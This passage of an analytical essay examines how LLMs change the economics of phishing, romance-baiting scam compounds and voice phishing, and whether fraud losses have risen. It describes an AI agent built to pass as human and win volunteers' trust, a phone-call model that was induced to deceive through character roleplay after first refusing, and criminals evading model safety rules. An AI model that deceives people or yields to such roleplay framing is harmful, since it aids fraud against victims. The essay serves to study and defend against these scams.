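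Together, the two papers give a rough idea of the options an attacker now has to choose between, though neither makes the comparison below. The click rates, the three cents and the seven minutes of work come from the German test, and the cost of sending comes from the other study. The hourly wages for a person writing by hand are the two in Heiding and colleagues' calculations, $2.25 (a global average) and $34.55 (the US average).

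| For 1,000 targets | Clicks | Cost of research and writing | Cost of sending | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic email | about 40 | almost nothing | $10 | $0.25 |
| Tailored by AI | about 100 | $30 | $10 | $0.40 |
| Tailored by hand | about 242 | $260 to $4,000 | $10 | $1.10 to $17 |

Before LLMs, an attacker who wanted more than 40 clicks from these thousand people had to put in about 117 hours of work, or three full-time weeks. Now the attacker can use AI to get 60 more clicks for $30, with one graphics card running for half a day. Going from 100 clicks to 242 still takes three weeks of work, and each of those further clicks costs between $1.60 and $28, compared with 50 cents for each click AI added.

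The tradeoff between quality and scale has shifted, but it still exists. Handmade emails still get the best results and cost the most, while generic emails produce the cheapest clicks. For $270, an attacker who pays the lower wage can send 27,000 generic emails and expect about 1,080 clicks, 6,750 AI-tailored emails and expect about 675, or 1,000 handmade emails and expect 242. An attacker who can email anybody therefore has little reason to tailor anything if every click is worth the same. AI tailoring makes most sense when the list of targets is limited, such as the staff of one company or the customers of one bank, and the attacker wants more clicks from it than generic emails would get.

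AI tailoring isn't scalable by Herley's definition, because twice as many emails cost twice as much. But at three cents a person, the cost hardly restrains anyone.

### Whether the clicks turn into profit

To get from clicks to money, one needs to know how many of the people who click go on to lose something, and how much. Heiding and colleagues model the expected revenue from one email as

m × p × q

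where m is the takings from a successful fraud, p is the chance of a click, and q is the chance that a click leads to a payment. They set m at $136, an industry estimate, and took p from their experiment. Their profit per hour is this revenue minus the cost of the email and of the attacker's time, divided by the hours of human work. The table gives their results for an attacker who could otherwise earn the global average wage.

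| Share of clicks that bring in money (q) | Ordinary spam | Human experts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$1.90 | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| 2.35% | −$0.80 | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| 7.9% | $2.70 | $9.40 | $341.90 |

At US wages, the spam and the experts' emails lose money at every value of q, and the AI emails lose money only at the lowest.

The comparison understates the hourly earnings of the human methods. It counts half an hour of work for each person who received the experts' email, although the experts wrote one letter for the whole group. If that half hour were counted only once, their letter would have earned about $80 an hour at the middle value of q, not far below the AI's $98. The same letter would not work on a more varied group, as Heiding and colleagues point out, so the advantage of AI should grow with the number and variety of targets. The comparison also counts 15 minutes of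 work for each ordinary spam email, although no spammer spends that long on one.

An attacker also has to build the software first. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this takes 260 hours, worth $16,120 at an engineer's wage. Dividing that sum by the profit on each email gives the number of people an attacker has to reach before the investment pays off:

- 2,832 people if 7.9% of clicks bring in money
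- 9,878 people if 2.35% do
- 45,860 people if 0.6% do

These figures assume that more than half of all recipients click. At the 10% click rate from the German test, with everything else unchanged, the attacker would need to email about 16,000 people to break even in the first case and 69,000 in the second. In the third, the attacker would lose a fraction of a cent on each email, so the investment would never pay off. The cost of building the software may fall, since AI can now write much of it.

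The least reliable number is q, the share of phishing clicks that end in a loss. No one has good data on it, so Heiding and colleagues borrowed figures from marketing for the share of website visitors who buy something. Their low value is the rate for real estate, their middle value is the median for all industries, and their high value is the rate for food and drink. They acknowledge that crime may be different. They also leave out the work that follows a click, which they say probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

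With a 4% click rate and the middle value of q, the model predicts that a generic email should bring in about 13 cents. The spam campaign in the previous section earned $2,800 from 350 million emails, or less than a thousandth of a cent each. The model's figure is about 16,000 times as high, though the two cases aren't equivalent, because the campaign sold pills instead of stealing passwords and filters presumably stopped most of its emails. Click rates from experiments, multiplied by conversion rates from honest businesses, are a poor guide to what an attacker earns, so the model's ranking of the methods is more believable than its dollar amounts.

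### What attackers have used AI for

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) looked for AI-written text in hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They couldn't know for certain whether AI had written any particular email, but almost all those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 must have been written by people. The researchers ran AI detectors on these older emails to see how often the detectors mislabeled human writing as AI-generated, and took this error rate into account when they measured the later emails.

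By one estimate, AI was writing at least 51% of spam by April 2025, and about 14% of business email compromise messages, in which someone poses as a colleague, executive or supplier to redirect a payment. This kind of fraud depends most on knowing the victim, so one would look there first for AI tailoring.

Most of the attackers seem to have used AI to edit their emails. Hao, quoted by Columbia Engineering, said they were mainly fixing typos and grammar and had not changed their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that they also produced reworded versions of the same email, apparently to test which worked best. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence similarly told Reuters that people were using its model Claude to make their messages more believable.

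The costs above may explain this, since a spammer pays once to have an LLM correct an email and can then send it to ten million people, whereas tailoring costs something for every recipient. The low figure for business email compromise is more surprising. Perhaps these criminals write so few emails that automating the writing saves them little, and they spend most of their effort learning who pays whom.

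But the study may have missed the most careful attacks, because it covers only emails that Barracuda detected, and the German test suggests that filters can miss nearly all AI-tailored ones. A detector that recognises AI writing also can't show whether an email contained anything personal. Even a small number of AI-tailored emails could matter. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 Barracuda report in which spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches.

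Newer figures are higher but less reliable. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a research survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues, cites an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails. "Signs of AI use" is a looser standard than Hao's, and a company that sells email security has some incentive to report a large number. The survey also cites click rates of up to 54% for AI phishing "operations", compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues measured the same two rates on their volunteers, so the industry reports have probably presented a result from about 50 people, who were given gift cards, as a finding about organised crime.

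These studies do not report the most useful number, the share of real phishing emails each year that AI has tailored to the recipient. Francia and colleagues examined complaints to the FBI and industry reports on breaches, and concluded that these sources count such different things that they can't reliably show whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

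## Can AI take over the long conversations and phone calls that fraud depends on?

A single phishing email can steal a password, but other frauds take weeks of conversation. In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster befriends or courts the victim by text, then steers them into a fake investment. Somebody has to answer every message, remember what the victim said and follow up on it later. One worker can keep dozens of these chats going, but not thousands, so a gang that wants more victims has to find more workers.

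Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia get many of their workers through human trafficking, and hold them in compounds. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the others included managers, smugglers and money launderers. They also identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. They report that managers set quotas, threaten workers who miss them, and keep workers in debt with inflated charges, such as one insider's bill for "breathing seaside air".

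### Who does what in a romance-baiting scam

Gressel and colleagues call the three stages of the scam hook, line and sinker.

In the hook, workers send many casual messages, often pretending to have the wrong number. When someone replies, the worker finds out their age, job, family background and investing experience. The team then drops people who have little money, seldom reply or stay suspicious. Senders of the "Nigerian prince" email did this sorting before anyone replied, but labour in the compounds is cheap enough to do it in conversation.

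The "line" stage of the scam lasts weeks or months. The worker follows a playbook to play a character and becomes part of the victim's daily routine. One survivor of this work had played a successful woman in her thirties. The character worked in the beauty industry because most men wouldn't ask about the details. If the victim wants a video call, the worker may use face-swapping software.

Once the victim trusts the character, the worker hands the conversation to senior staff for the sinker. They introduce a fake investment platform, often let the victim withdraw a small profit, and then press for larger sums. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, they invent fees and "system errors". Of the 145 insiders, 127 described such handovers.

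Gressel and colleagues worked out the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using survivors' sketches of the floor plan and figures that personnel staff confirmed. About 260 people (87%) worked on the hook and the line. The rest handled the sinker, senior management, money laundering and technology. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, which is a lot to infer from one division. Still, most of the division's work was scripted text chat, which LLMs do well.

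### A week of texting with an AI

To test whether an LLM could do the work of the line, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community and its contacts, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

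Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, though they kept the chat platonic. The agent mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. An ordinary chatbot replies instantly, in long, error-free paragraphs, and never starts a conversation. The researchers therefore added software that split up the messages, put in typos, delayed the replies and stopped them overnight. Every morning, the software gave the model a summary of each previous day and the last 20 messages. If a volunteer went quiet, another LLM judged whether they would welcome a friendly message.

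On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI's request succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the person's. Volunteers also trusted the AI more, rating it 3.78 out of 5 on average and the person 3.31 (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*). If there were no real difference in trust, a gap this large would turn up less than once in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.007).

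The trust result is fairly solid, at least for these volunteers, because everyone rated both partners, so differences between trusting and suspicious people largely cancel out. The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and in how connected people felt. It also scored higher on reliability, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The result for the app is weaker. In a group of 22, the percentages correspond to about ten people installing the AI's app and four installing the human's, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference. Under a standard test for paired answers (McNemar's exact test), the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The requests also differed, because the person recommended a puzzle game while the AI asked for help trying out an app it claimed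 to have programmed. Some people would do that as a favour to a friend but not bother with a game.

Installing a harmless app also costs nothing, so we can't infer from the experiment how many of the ten would have sent $10,000 to a fake investment platform. The experiment does show that an AI can get a stranger to like it and do it a small favour, which is roughly what a syndicate needs before the handover.

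The study doesn't show that AI is better at this than professional scammers. Greenberg describes the human texter as an expert in romance scams, but according to the paper, the human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice. But a trafficked worker juggling dozens of chats may give each victim less attention, and attention seems to have been a large part of the AI's appeal. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener".

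According to Greenberg, only one volunteer worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. Yet when told that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which. The chats must have contained clues that they had overlooked or excused, such as when the AI forgot someone's name and apologised for being forgetful. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight bias, but that only makes people feel that they knew all along and wouldn't lead nearly all of them to the right answer. The deception might therefore work less well on people who expect strangers online to be AIs.

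The experiment also skipped the start of the hook, when most people ignore the message, because the volunteers had agreed to chat every day. It lasted only a week, while real scams can last months. An LLM can probably keep a conversation going for longer than that. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built a system called Chatterbox that holds long conversations with real scammers to study their methods. But scammers have a reason to keep talking, so they are easier to keep in a conversation than a wary stranger.

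### What the compounds use AI for

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders about AI in more detail. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to improve the tone of rough drafts, translate messages, and suggest replies based on the chat so far. One worker who spoke no English said the work was "all ChatGPT now".

More ambitious uses were less common. Some teams had LLMs write varied opening messages, and some were testing a system that let one worker use an LLM to answer several victims at once. The researchers saw growing automation of the hook and the early part of the line, but nobody reported AI agents running the whole line or a whole scam.

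OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that was probably based around Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for scam compounds. Its members used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate and write messages to victims, and forge documents such as passports and legal notices. They ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and posed as police officers collecting fines. Judging by their messages, they may have been in contact with hundreds of targets.

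The same network used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, which promised flights, meals and visas, and to keep records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations mentioned escape attempts. Since the network was still recruiting chatters, AI was apparently assisting them rather than replacing them.

Another Cambodian network had gone further. It ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls "Date Bait". Men who clicked on an advertisement met a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what kind of woman they wanted and sent them to the messaging app Telegram. There, automated messages and human workers continued the flirtation. A human "mentor" then took over and used ChatGPT to write messages pressing the victim to pay for a series of "tasks".

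In this case AI had replaced some of the labour in the hook, though the network still had a department called the "Reception Team". OpenAI considered the combination unusual. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an earlier OpenAI report, found that the groups OpenAI banned were mostly fitting AI into their existing ways of working.

These sources would probably miss the most automated scams. OpenAI can't see what criminals do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Gressel and colleagues found most of their insiders through charities and survivor networks, which wouldn't lead them to a scam that has no workers. So there is good evidence that the compounds still depend on people, but much less about what small gangs outside them do.

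### Automated phone calls and cloned voices

Phone fraud has the same labour problem, because a caller can talk to only one person at a time. AI speech synthesis can help criminals by giving a program a human-sounding voice, which is enough to impersonate a bank clerk the victim has never met. AI can also clone a particular person's voice, but this still takes some research on each victim. To pose as someone's daughter, a criminal needs a recording of her and has to know whom to call.

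In *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) built an automated caller from commercial services. One service transcribed the other person's speech, an LLM wrote a reply, and another service read it aloud over the phone. The LLM refused when the researchers told it to deceive people, but cooperated when they asked it to play a character who genuinely needed the information.

The AI caller phoned 240 people who were playing employees of an invented company and knew some of its secrets. It got sensitive information from 52% of them. The figure was 77% among those who had received no warning about such calls and 33% among those given the strongest warning. These rates probably exaggerate the danger, because the participants had nothing to lose and may have thought that cooperating was part of the exercise.

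Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on the warning, which works out to about 38 cents a call. An AI-tailored email costs only three to five cents. In the earlier example, where one person in 10,000 would lose $2,000, an attacker could afford to spend up to 20 cents per person. Calling everyone at 38 cents each would lose money, but the attacker would break even with a list on which likely victims were twice as common.

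Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, surveyed a much larger group of 4,100 American adults. Each participant heard a recording of a scam call or read a transcript, then said whether they would do what the caller asked. 16.5% said they would or might, and the figure reached 36% for a cloned voice posing as a relative in distress. The recordings didn't copy the voices of participants' own relatives, so the survey mainly tested the story. The figures also include people who were unsure, and nobody had to decide during a live call.

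The best AI voices sounded about as human as real people, and the best predictor of whether people would comply was how persuasive the caller seemed. Listeners may also be poor at telling AI voices from human ones. In a small test, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people often mistook AI voices with hesitations and breathing sounds for human, and labelled some real people as AI because they sounded monotonous.

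Heiding and colleagues think the main danger is that AI makes the calls cheaper, not that it is superhumanly persuasive. They estimate that a human caller paid US wages would lose the scammer about $27 an hour, while three of the six AI voice systems would earn between $1 and $3 an hour. That profit is small, but a criminal could run many lines at once. The comparison depends on the wage, however, and phone gangs can hire people for less than US wages.

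Okta's *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (2026) describes Work Panel, a system that criminals were using to steal employees' passwords by phone. Okta, which manages logins for businesses, obtained material about the system. A hired caller picks an employee from a commercial contact database, rings them and talks them through a fake login page, while a manager watches and changes the page to match the conversation. The callers earn money only when they succeed, and they can't see the passwords they help to steal. Okta thinks AI probably wrote much of the software, but the gang used people to make the calls.

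Other criminals have started to automate the talking. A Mexican phishing service called Balonx Sistema rents its tools to fraudsters by the week. The security company Group-IB found a module called CallFlow in the service's leaked code. CallFlow uses an LLM to phone bank customers and speak as a bank representative named Carolina, and by default it can make 30 calls at once. It was still in development, however. The service as a whole had collected data from more than 1,100 people, but Group-IB did not trace any of these thefts to the AI calls.

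The evidence of harm is stronger for the GXC Team, a group whose phishing kit included automated calls with a human-sounding AI voice. According to Group-IB, the voice claimed to be from the victim's bank and asked for the codes that confirm a login. Spanish authorities attribute millions of euros in losses to the group. The operation also stole passwords and intercepted codes sent by text message, so it isn't clear how much the calls contributed to those losses. The group also didn't need to clone a particular person's voice, since few people know what their bank's staff sound like.

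Criminals can also use a legitimate company's automated service. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a phone-fraud gang stole more than $4.7 million from a cryptocurrency investor after apparently first contacting him through Google Assistant.

### Is forced labour cheap enough to delay automation?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than an LLM. For example, suppose a worker keeps up 30 chats and costs the syndicate $15 a day in food, space and guards (an invented figure). Each chat then costs 50 cents a day, and an AI agent would have to cost less than that to be worth using.

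Syndicates also make money by ransoming their workers. One survivor's family paid $40,000. If a syndicate collected that much for one worker in ten after a year, the ransoms would average $11 a day per worker, and the net cost of a chat would fall to about 13 cents a day. Yisroel Mirsky, a co-author of the paper, told Greenberg that the syndicates may not "feel forced to automate".

Forced labour's advantage over LLMs may not last. LLM prices have been falling, and scam compounds are large and visible, and police are raiding them more often. Erin West, a former prosecutor who runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that with AI, scammers could do the same work in a two-bedroom apartment. A small gang without forced labour would compare the price of an LLM with the wages of paid workers, so it might automate well before the syndicates do.

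Automating the chat would still leave the rest of the work. Suppose AI took over the hook and the line at no cost, and the Myanmar division retrained all 300 of its people for the jobs that 13% of them do now. It could then handle at most about 7.7 times as many victims (1 divided by 0.13). That would be a huge increase in harm, but much less than one might expect from making conversation free. The estimate is rough because some of the 13% manage the chat workers and would no longer be needed for that, while others launder money, and an AI that chats well would do little to speed that up.

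The sinker is likely to be the last stage that AI takes over. Insiders said that syndicates give it only to their most skilled people, because a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. That reason weakens as AI makes preparation cheaper. But victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and when $50,000 is at stake, raising the chance of payment by one percentage point is worth $500. A syndicate can therefore afford to pay a person for this stage until AI does it just as well.

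## Have fraud losses risen because of AI?

Americans reported losing about five times as much money to internet crime in 2025 as in 2020. AI may well have contributed, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much. They record what victims lost and, since 2025, whether victims mentioned AI, but not what the same people would have lost without it.

The main official count comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people report online crime to the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI account for $893 million, or about 4% of the losses. Most of that money, $632 million, was lost to investment fraud, which cost victims $8.6 billion altogether.

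Surveys produce higher totals than official reports because many victims never contact the authorities. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in early 2026 for *United States of Scams* (2026). About 6% said they had lost money to a scam in 2025, which would be some 15 million people, and Gallup estimates that they lost $68 billion. Among the 472 respondents who described a scam in their household, 12% said it had involved AI or a deepfake (a fabricated recording or image of a real person).

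The $68 billion estimate is very uncertain, and Gallup's 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. The median loss was only $500, but a few people lost tens of thousands of dollars, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of them happened to be in the sample.

Comparing different surveys would also give a misleading trend. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) estimates that 33% of American adults experienced a scam in 2024 and lost at least $42.7 billion that was not refunded. Comparing those estimates with Gallup's figures for 2025 would imply that the number of victims fell by four-fifths in a year while their losses rose by more than half, but the surveys were presumably measuring different things. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) gives a much higher figure for daily attempts than Gallup's 41%, even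 though the two polls were published within a week of each other.

### Why counting mentions of AI doesn't work

The FBI uses a very loose test, labeling a complaint "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. A complaint from a victim who suspects that a caller's voice was cloned would meet the test, even if the suspicion is wrong. A complaint from someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people would apparently meet it too.

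The label also misses a lot of AI use, because victims usually can't tell who or what wrote a message. The FBI reports that Americans lost $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and blames organised groups in Southeast Asia for most of them. If the compound insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed are typical in using ChatGPT every day, AI played some part in most of those losses, which are many times the $632 million recorded under the label.

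But the compounds were already stealing large sums before ChatGPT existed. If a worker uses it to tidy a message that would have succeeded anyway, AI adds nothing to the loss. So the 4% could overstate the extra harm from AI even if it greatly understates how often criminals use it.

The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because it would be the same if AI had played no part in the remaining $8 billion.

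Gallup's 12% has similar problems, and Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. It is also much higher than the 2% of IC3 complaints that mention AI, probably in part because Gallup asked everyone directly, while people filing complaints may not think to mention it. The 12% is a share of scams, and the share of money lost could be very different, so it doesn't follow that AI scams cost Americans 12% of $68 billion, or about $8 billion. In the IC3 figures, complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

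### Losses were already rising before ChatGPT

Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) were $1.1 billion in 2015 and had nearly quadrupled by 2020, before criminals had any useful LLM. The totals since then are as follows.

| Year | Reported losses | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
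| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so nearly all of the first three years' losses came before it. Losses grew faster in percentage terms before its release than after.

AI may still have affected losses, but any estimate of its effect depends on what one assumes would have happened without it. If losses had kept rising by the same number of dollars a year as they did between 2020 and 2022, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025. The actual figure was $1.4 billion higher, and one could attribute the difference to AI. If losses had kept rising by the same percentage, they would have reached about $40 billion, and one could conclude that AI prevented $19 billion of fraud. Neither conclusion is reliable, because the pandemic moved much of life online between 2020 and 2022, which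 makes those years a poor guide to what was normal.

Cryptocurrency is an obvious alternative explanation for the long rise, since it made it easier for criminals to collect money that banks can't take back. It was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses in 2025, more than half of the total. However, cryptocurrency losses rose by 22% that year while all other losses rose by about 30%, so cryptocurrency can't explain all of the latest increase.

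Changes in reporting also affect the loss figures. In 2025 an FBI programme contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency scams, and 78% of them hadn't known they were being scammed. Some presumably went on to file complaints they would otherwise have filed later or never. Another $1.4 billion of losses comes from people who fell for "recovery scams", in which a fraudster offers to get back money the victim has already lost. The FBI notes that these losses may include the original theft.

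The figures contain plain errors as well. One table lists $546 million in cryptocurrency losses for Oregon, while another lists only $193 million in losses of every kind for the state. Losses from complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency total $659 million in one table and $742 million in another.

### Did the frauds that AI helps most grow fastest?

Comparing types of fraud is more informative than looking at the total. If AI were driving the increase, losses should have grown fastest where criminals most need to write, converse or know their victim, and more slowly in areas like card and cheque fraud, where a thief often doesn't need to persuade the victim of anything. The table compares the FBI's counts for 2023 and 2025. The averages are losses divided by complaints.

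| Type of crime | Change in complaints | Change in losses | Average loss, 2023 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support scams | +27% | +131% | $24,600 | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | +128% | +102% | $27,800 | $24,600 |
| Investment fraud | +84% | +89% | $115,500 | $118,500 |
| Card and cheque fraud | +37% | +63% | $12,700 | $15,100 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | +30% | +42% | $36,600 | $40,100 |
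| Business email compromise | +15% | +3% | $137,100 | $123,000 |

Business email compromise, the type of fraud that depends most on knowing the victim, hardly grew. Romance fraud grew more slowly than card fraud, although some romance scams will be counted as investment fraud, since each complaint is assigned only one type. Call centres, many of them in India, are largely responsible for the two types that grew fastest. The evidence in the previous section suggests that people still make most of those calls, though they may be using AI to write their scripts.

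The pattern doesn't fit the simple explanation that AI tailoring drives the growth, but it doesn't rule out a contribution. Banks and companies may have become better at stopping false invoices just as the invoices became more convincing. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze $1.16 billion in suspect transfers, many of them from business email compromise, and they froze 58% of that amount.

### What else the theory predicts

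Total fraud losses could rise for many reasons. If the tradeoff between quality and scale is weakening, the kinds of victims and approaches should change too.

**More victims of modest means.** Attackers who can easily tailor fraud to each victim should turn to people who weren't worth the effort before. Surveys by Gallup and the Aspen Institute can't show whether careful fraud against poorer people is growing, because their figures don't separate it from crude fraud, which has always reached everyone. Gallup found higher rates of victimisation among adults with lower incomes, and according to the Aspen Institute, adults earning under $25,000 were as likely to be scammed in 2024 as those earning over $100,000. But the most common starting point in Gallup's survey was a purchase on a website, and scammers can run a fake shop without knowing anything about its customers.

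The IC3 figures seem to be evidence against a wave of poorer victims. Such a wave should have lowered the average loss per complaint, but the average rose from about $5,300 in 2020 to $20,700 in 2025. People aged 60 and over, who tend to have more savings, account for about two-thirds of the increase in losses in 2025.

One reason for caution is that victims rarely report small losses to the federal authorities. In Gallup's survey, they reported 3% of scams that cost less than $125 and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. A large rise in $300 scams could therefore go almost unnoticed.

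The age data are also suspect. People aged 60 and over filed 1% of phishing complaints in 2023 and 25% in 2025. Their share of victims can't have grown that much in two years, so the change must come mostly from who complains, who gives an age or how the FBI sorts the complaints.

The figures for investment fraud fit the prediction a little better. Between 2024 and 2025, complaints rose by 52% but losses by only 32%, so the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. We would expect such a fall if scammers were targeting less wealthy people. But a victim who loses $118,500 is hardly poor, and the average had risen by even more between 2023 and 2024, from about $115,500 to $137,000.

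A scam gang used to need a fluent writer for each language, which was hardly worthwhile for one with a few million speakers. LLMs should have removed much of the protection this gave speakers of small languages. If the theory is right, fraud losses since 2022 should have risen faster in countries such as Estonia or Iceland, where almost nobody outside the country speaks the language, than in English-speaking countries, which never had this protection. The FBI's tables and Gallup's survey don't break down scams by language, so national fraud statistics would be a better test.

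The phishing figures don't establish whether a larger share of attempts is now tailored. Complaints fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025, while losses rose from $19 million to $216 million, so the average loss went from $63 to over $1,100. Criminals sending fewer and much better messages could produce this pattern. But these are the same complaints in which the ages changed implausibly, so the rise may have more to do with record-keeping than with crime. The complaints also come from people who noticed an attack and reported it, and nobody recorded whether the message was tailored. AI was writing about half of spam by 2025, but most of that seems to have been editing and rewording, which is weak evidence of tailoring.

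**More plausible openings.** Scammers who can handle replies with little effort no longer need an absurd email to discourage sceptics, so their openings should become more believable. Complaints about advance-fee fraud, which includes the Nigerian prince emails, fell by 4% between 2023 and 2025, while complaints about government impersonation more than doubled. That fits the prediction. But complaints about fake lotteries and inheritances, whose openings are no more believable than the prince's, rose by 35%. These categories describe the fraudster's story, not how well it was told. A better test would be to take scam emails from an archive such as Barracuda's, hide the dates, and ask people how believable each one is.

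### How little the criminal forums have changed

If AI had transformed cybercrime, criminals would presumably be talking about it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* looks for such talk in nearly 98,000 threads from cybercrime forums, started between ChatGPT's release and December 2025. The researchers, led from the University of Cambridge, sorted the threads by computer and read about 3,200 closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The team later added material up to July 2026.

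The researchers found a lot of interest but little change. In 2023, forum members were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots advertised by their sellers as free of safety rules, but few described doing anything useful with them. The apparent developers of one product admitted that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same results with well-known tricks. Since late 2024, members have complained that tricks for getting round the rules of mainstream models are hard to find and tend to stop working within days. The researchers conclude that safety rules do some good even when people can evade them, because the effort required makes it harder to work at scale.

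They argue that this is because technical skill was never the main obstacle. Most cybercriminals already used scripts and templates made by others, so an AI that writes code saved them little work. It was harder to run the business, which meant avoiding bans, handling customers and getting paid. Forum activity in 2026 supports this explanation. Many members have taken up Claude for programming since January, and they often announce a finished project and then complain that it makes no money.

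The study also found a case in which low-cost imitation made human attention more valuable. On forums about selling sexual chat, some of it fraudulent, members said customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a chatbot or a hired stranger. One member advised a seller who worked with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more. If victims of fraud become suspicious in the same way, automated conversations will lose some of their value to fraudsters as they spread.

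The sceptical case is strong on hacking. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* gives little support to the idea that AI is turning novices into capable hackers, and its advice to governments and industry is "don't panic". It cites a smaller study of 160 threads by Dupont and colleagues, which also found that members were mostly trying to get round the rules of mainstream models.

The study's evidence is much weaker for fraud. Anyone can join these forums, and their members are mostly small-time. The researchers say that their data offer "little direct insight" into fraud by professional groups, which took most of the money discussed in this section. They also make an exception for approach emails and scams that rely on conversation, where they found that AI did make a difference. Those tasks used to force a fraudster to choose between quality and scale.

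The researchers also argue that if AI tools worked well for crime, people would be selling them on the forums. That is reasonable for small operators, who buy most of what they use, but a large syndicate can build its own system and has no reason to advertise it. Some criminals also sell such tools elsewhere. Group-IB found AI phone calls in two of the phishing services described in the previous section.

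### How to find out

To settle the question, a study would need a better measure of losses and a comparison group. Repeating Gallup's survey every year with the same questions would help with the measure, but the sample is too small to detect a 26% rise, since the confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. By a rough calculation, a good chance of detecting that rise would require well over 100,000 respondents a year. Tracking the number of victims and the typical loss would be cheaper, because those figures depend less on a few very large losses.

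Language could supply the comparison group. LLMs learned to write convincingly in different languages at different times, and criminals had no control over when. Researchers could compare the years just before and after a model became fluent in a language:

effect of AI = (rise in losses in the newly fluent language) − (rise over the same years in languages where fluency did not change)

Suppose losses rose by 60% among speakers of the first language and 40% among speakers of the others. The 40% would cover everything the two groups had in common, such as cryptocurrency, and the other 20 points would be the estimated effect of AI. The researchers could check this by making the same comparison for card theft, which needs little writing. If card theft had also risen by an extra 20 points, something other than fluency was probably responsible. The method would exaggerate the effect if gangs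 had moved from the other languages to the first, so the researchers would also have to check that losses in the other languages hadn't fallen below their earlier trend.

Researchers could use decoys to test whether attackers are tailoring more of their messages. They would create several thousand fictional people with email addresses and public profiles, and randomly assign each one's apparent wealth and language. They would then count the fraudulent messages each one receives and how many mention something from the profile. Because wealth and language would be assigned at random, any difference in treatment would come from the attackers' choices. If careful attacks are spreading to ordinary people, the poorer decoys should receive a growing share of the tailored messages each year. The decoys can't lose money, so the test would measure attackers' behaviour and not harm.

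The most direct evidence may be in the scam compounds' records. Managers set quotas and track how much workers bring in, and police sometimes seize the compounds' computers. If some teams in a compound started using LLMs months before others, investigators could compare how much the early and late teams brought in per worker over the same months. The teams would have had the same bosses and ways of moving money, so if the early teams pulled ahead when they adopted AI and the late teams caught up after adopting it too, AI would be the most likely reason.

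## Does cheap tailoring make influence operations more effective?

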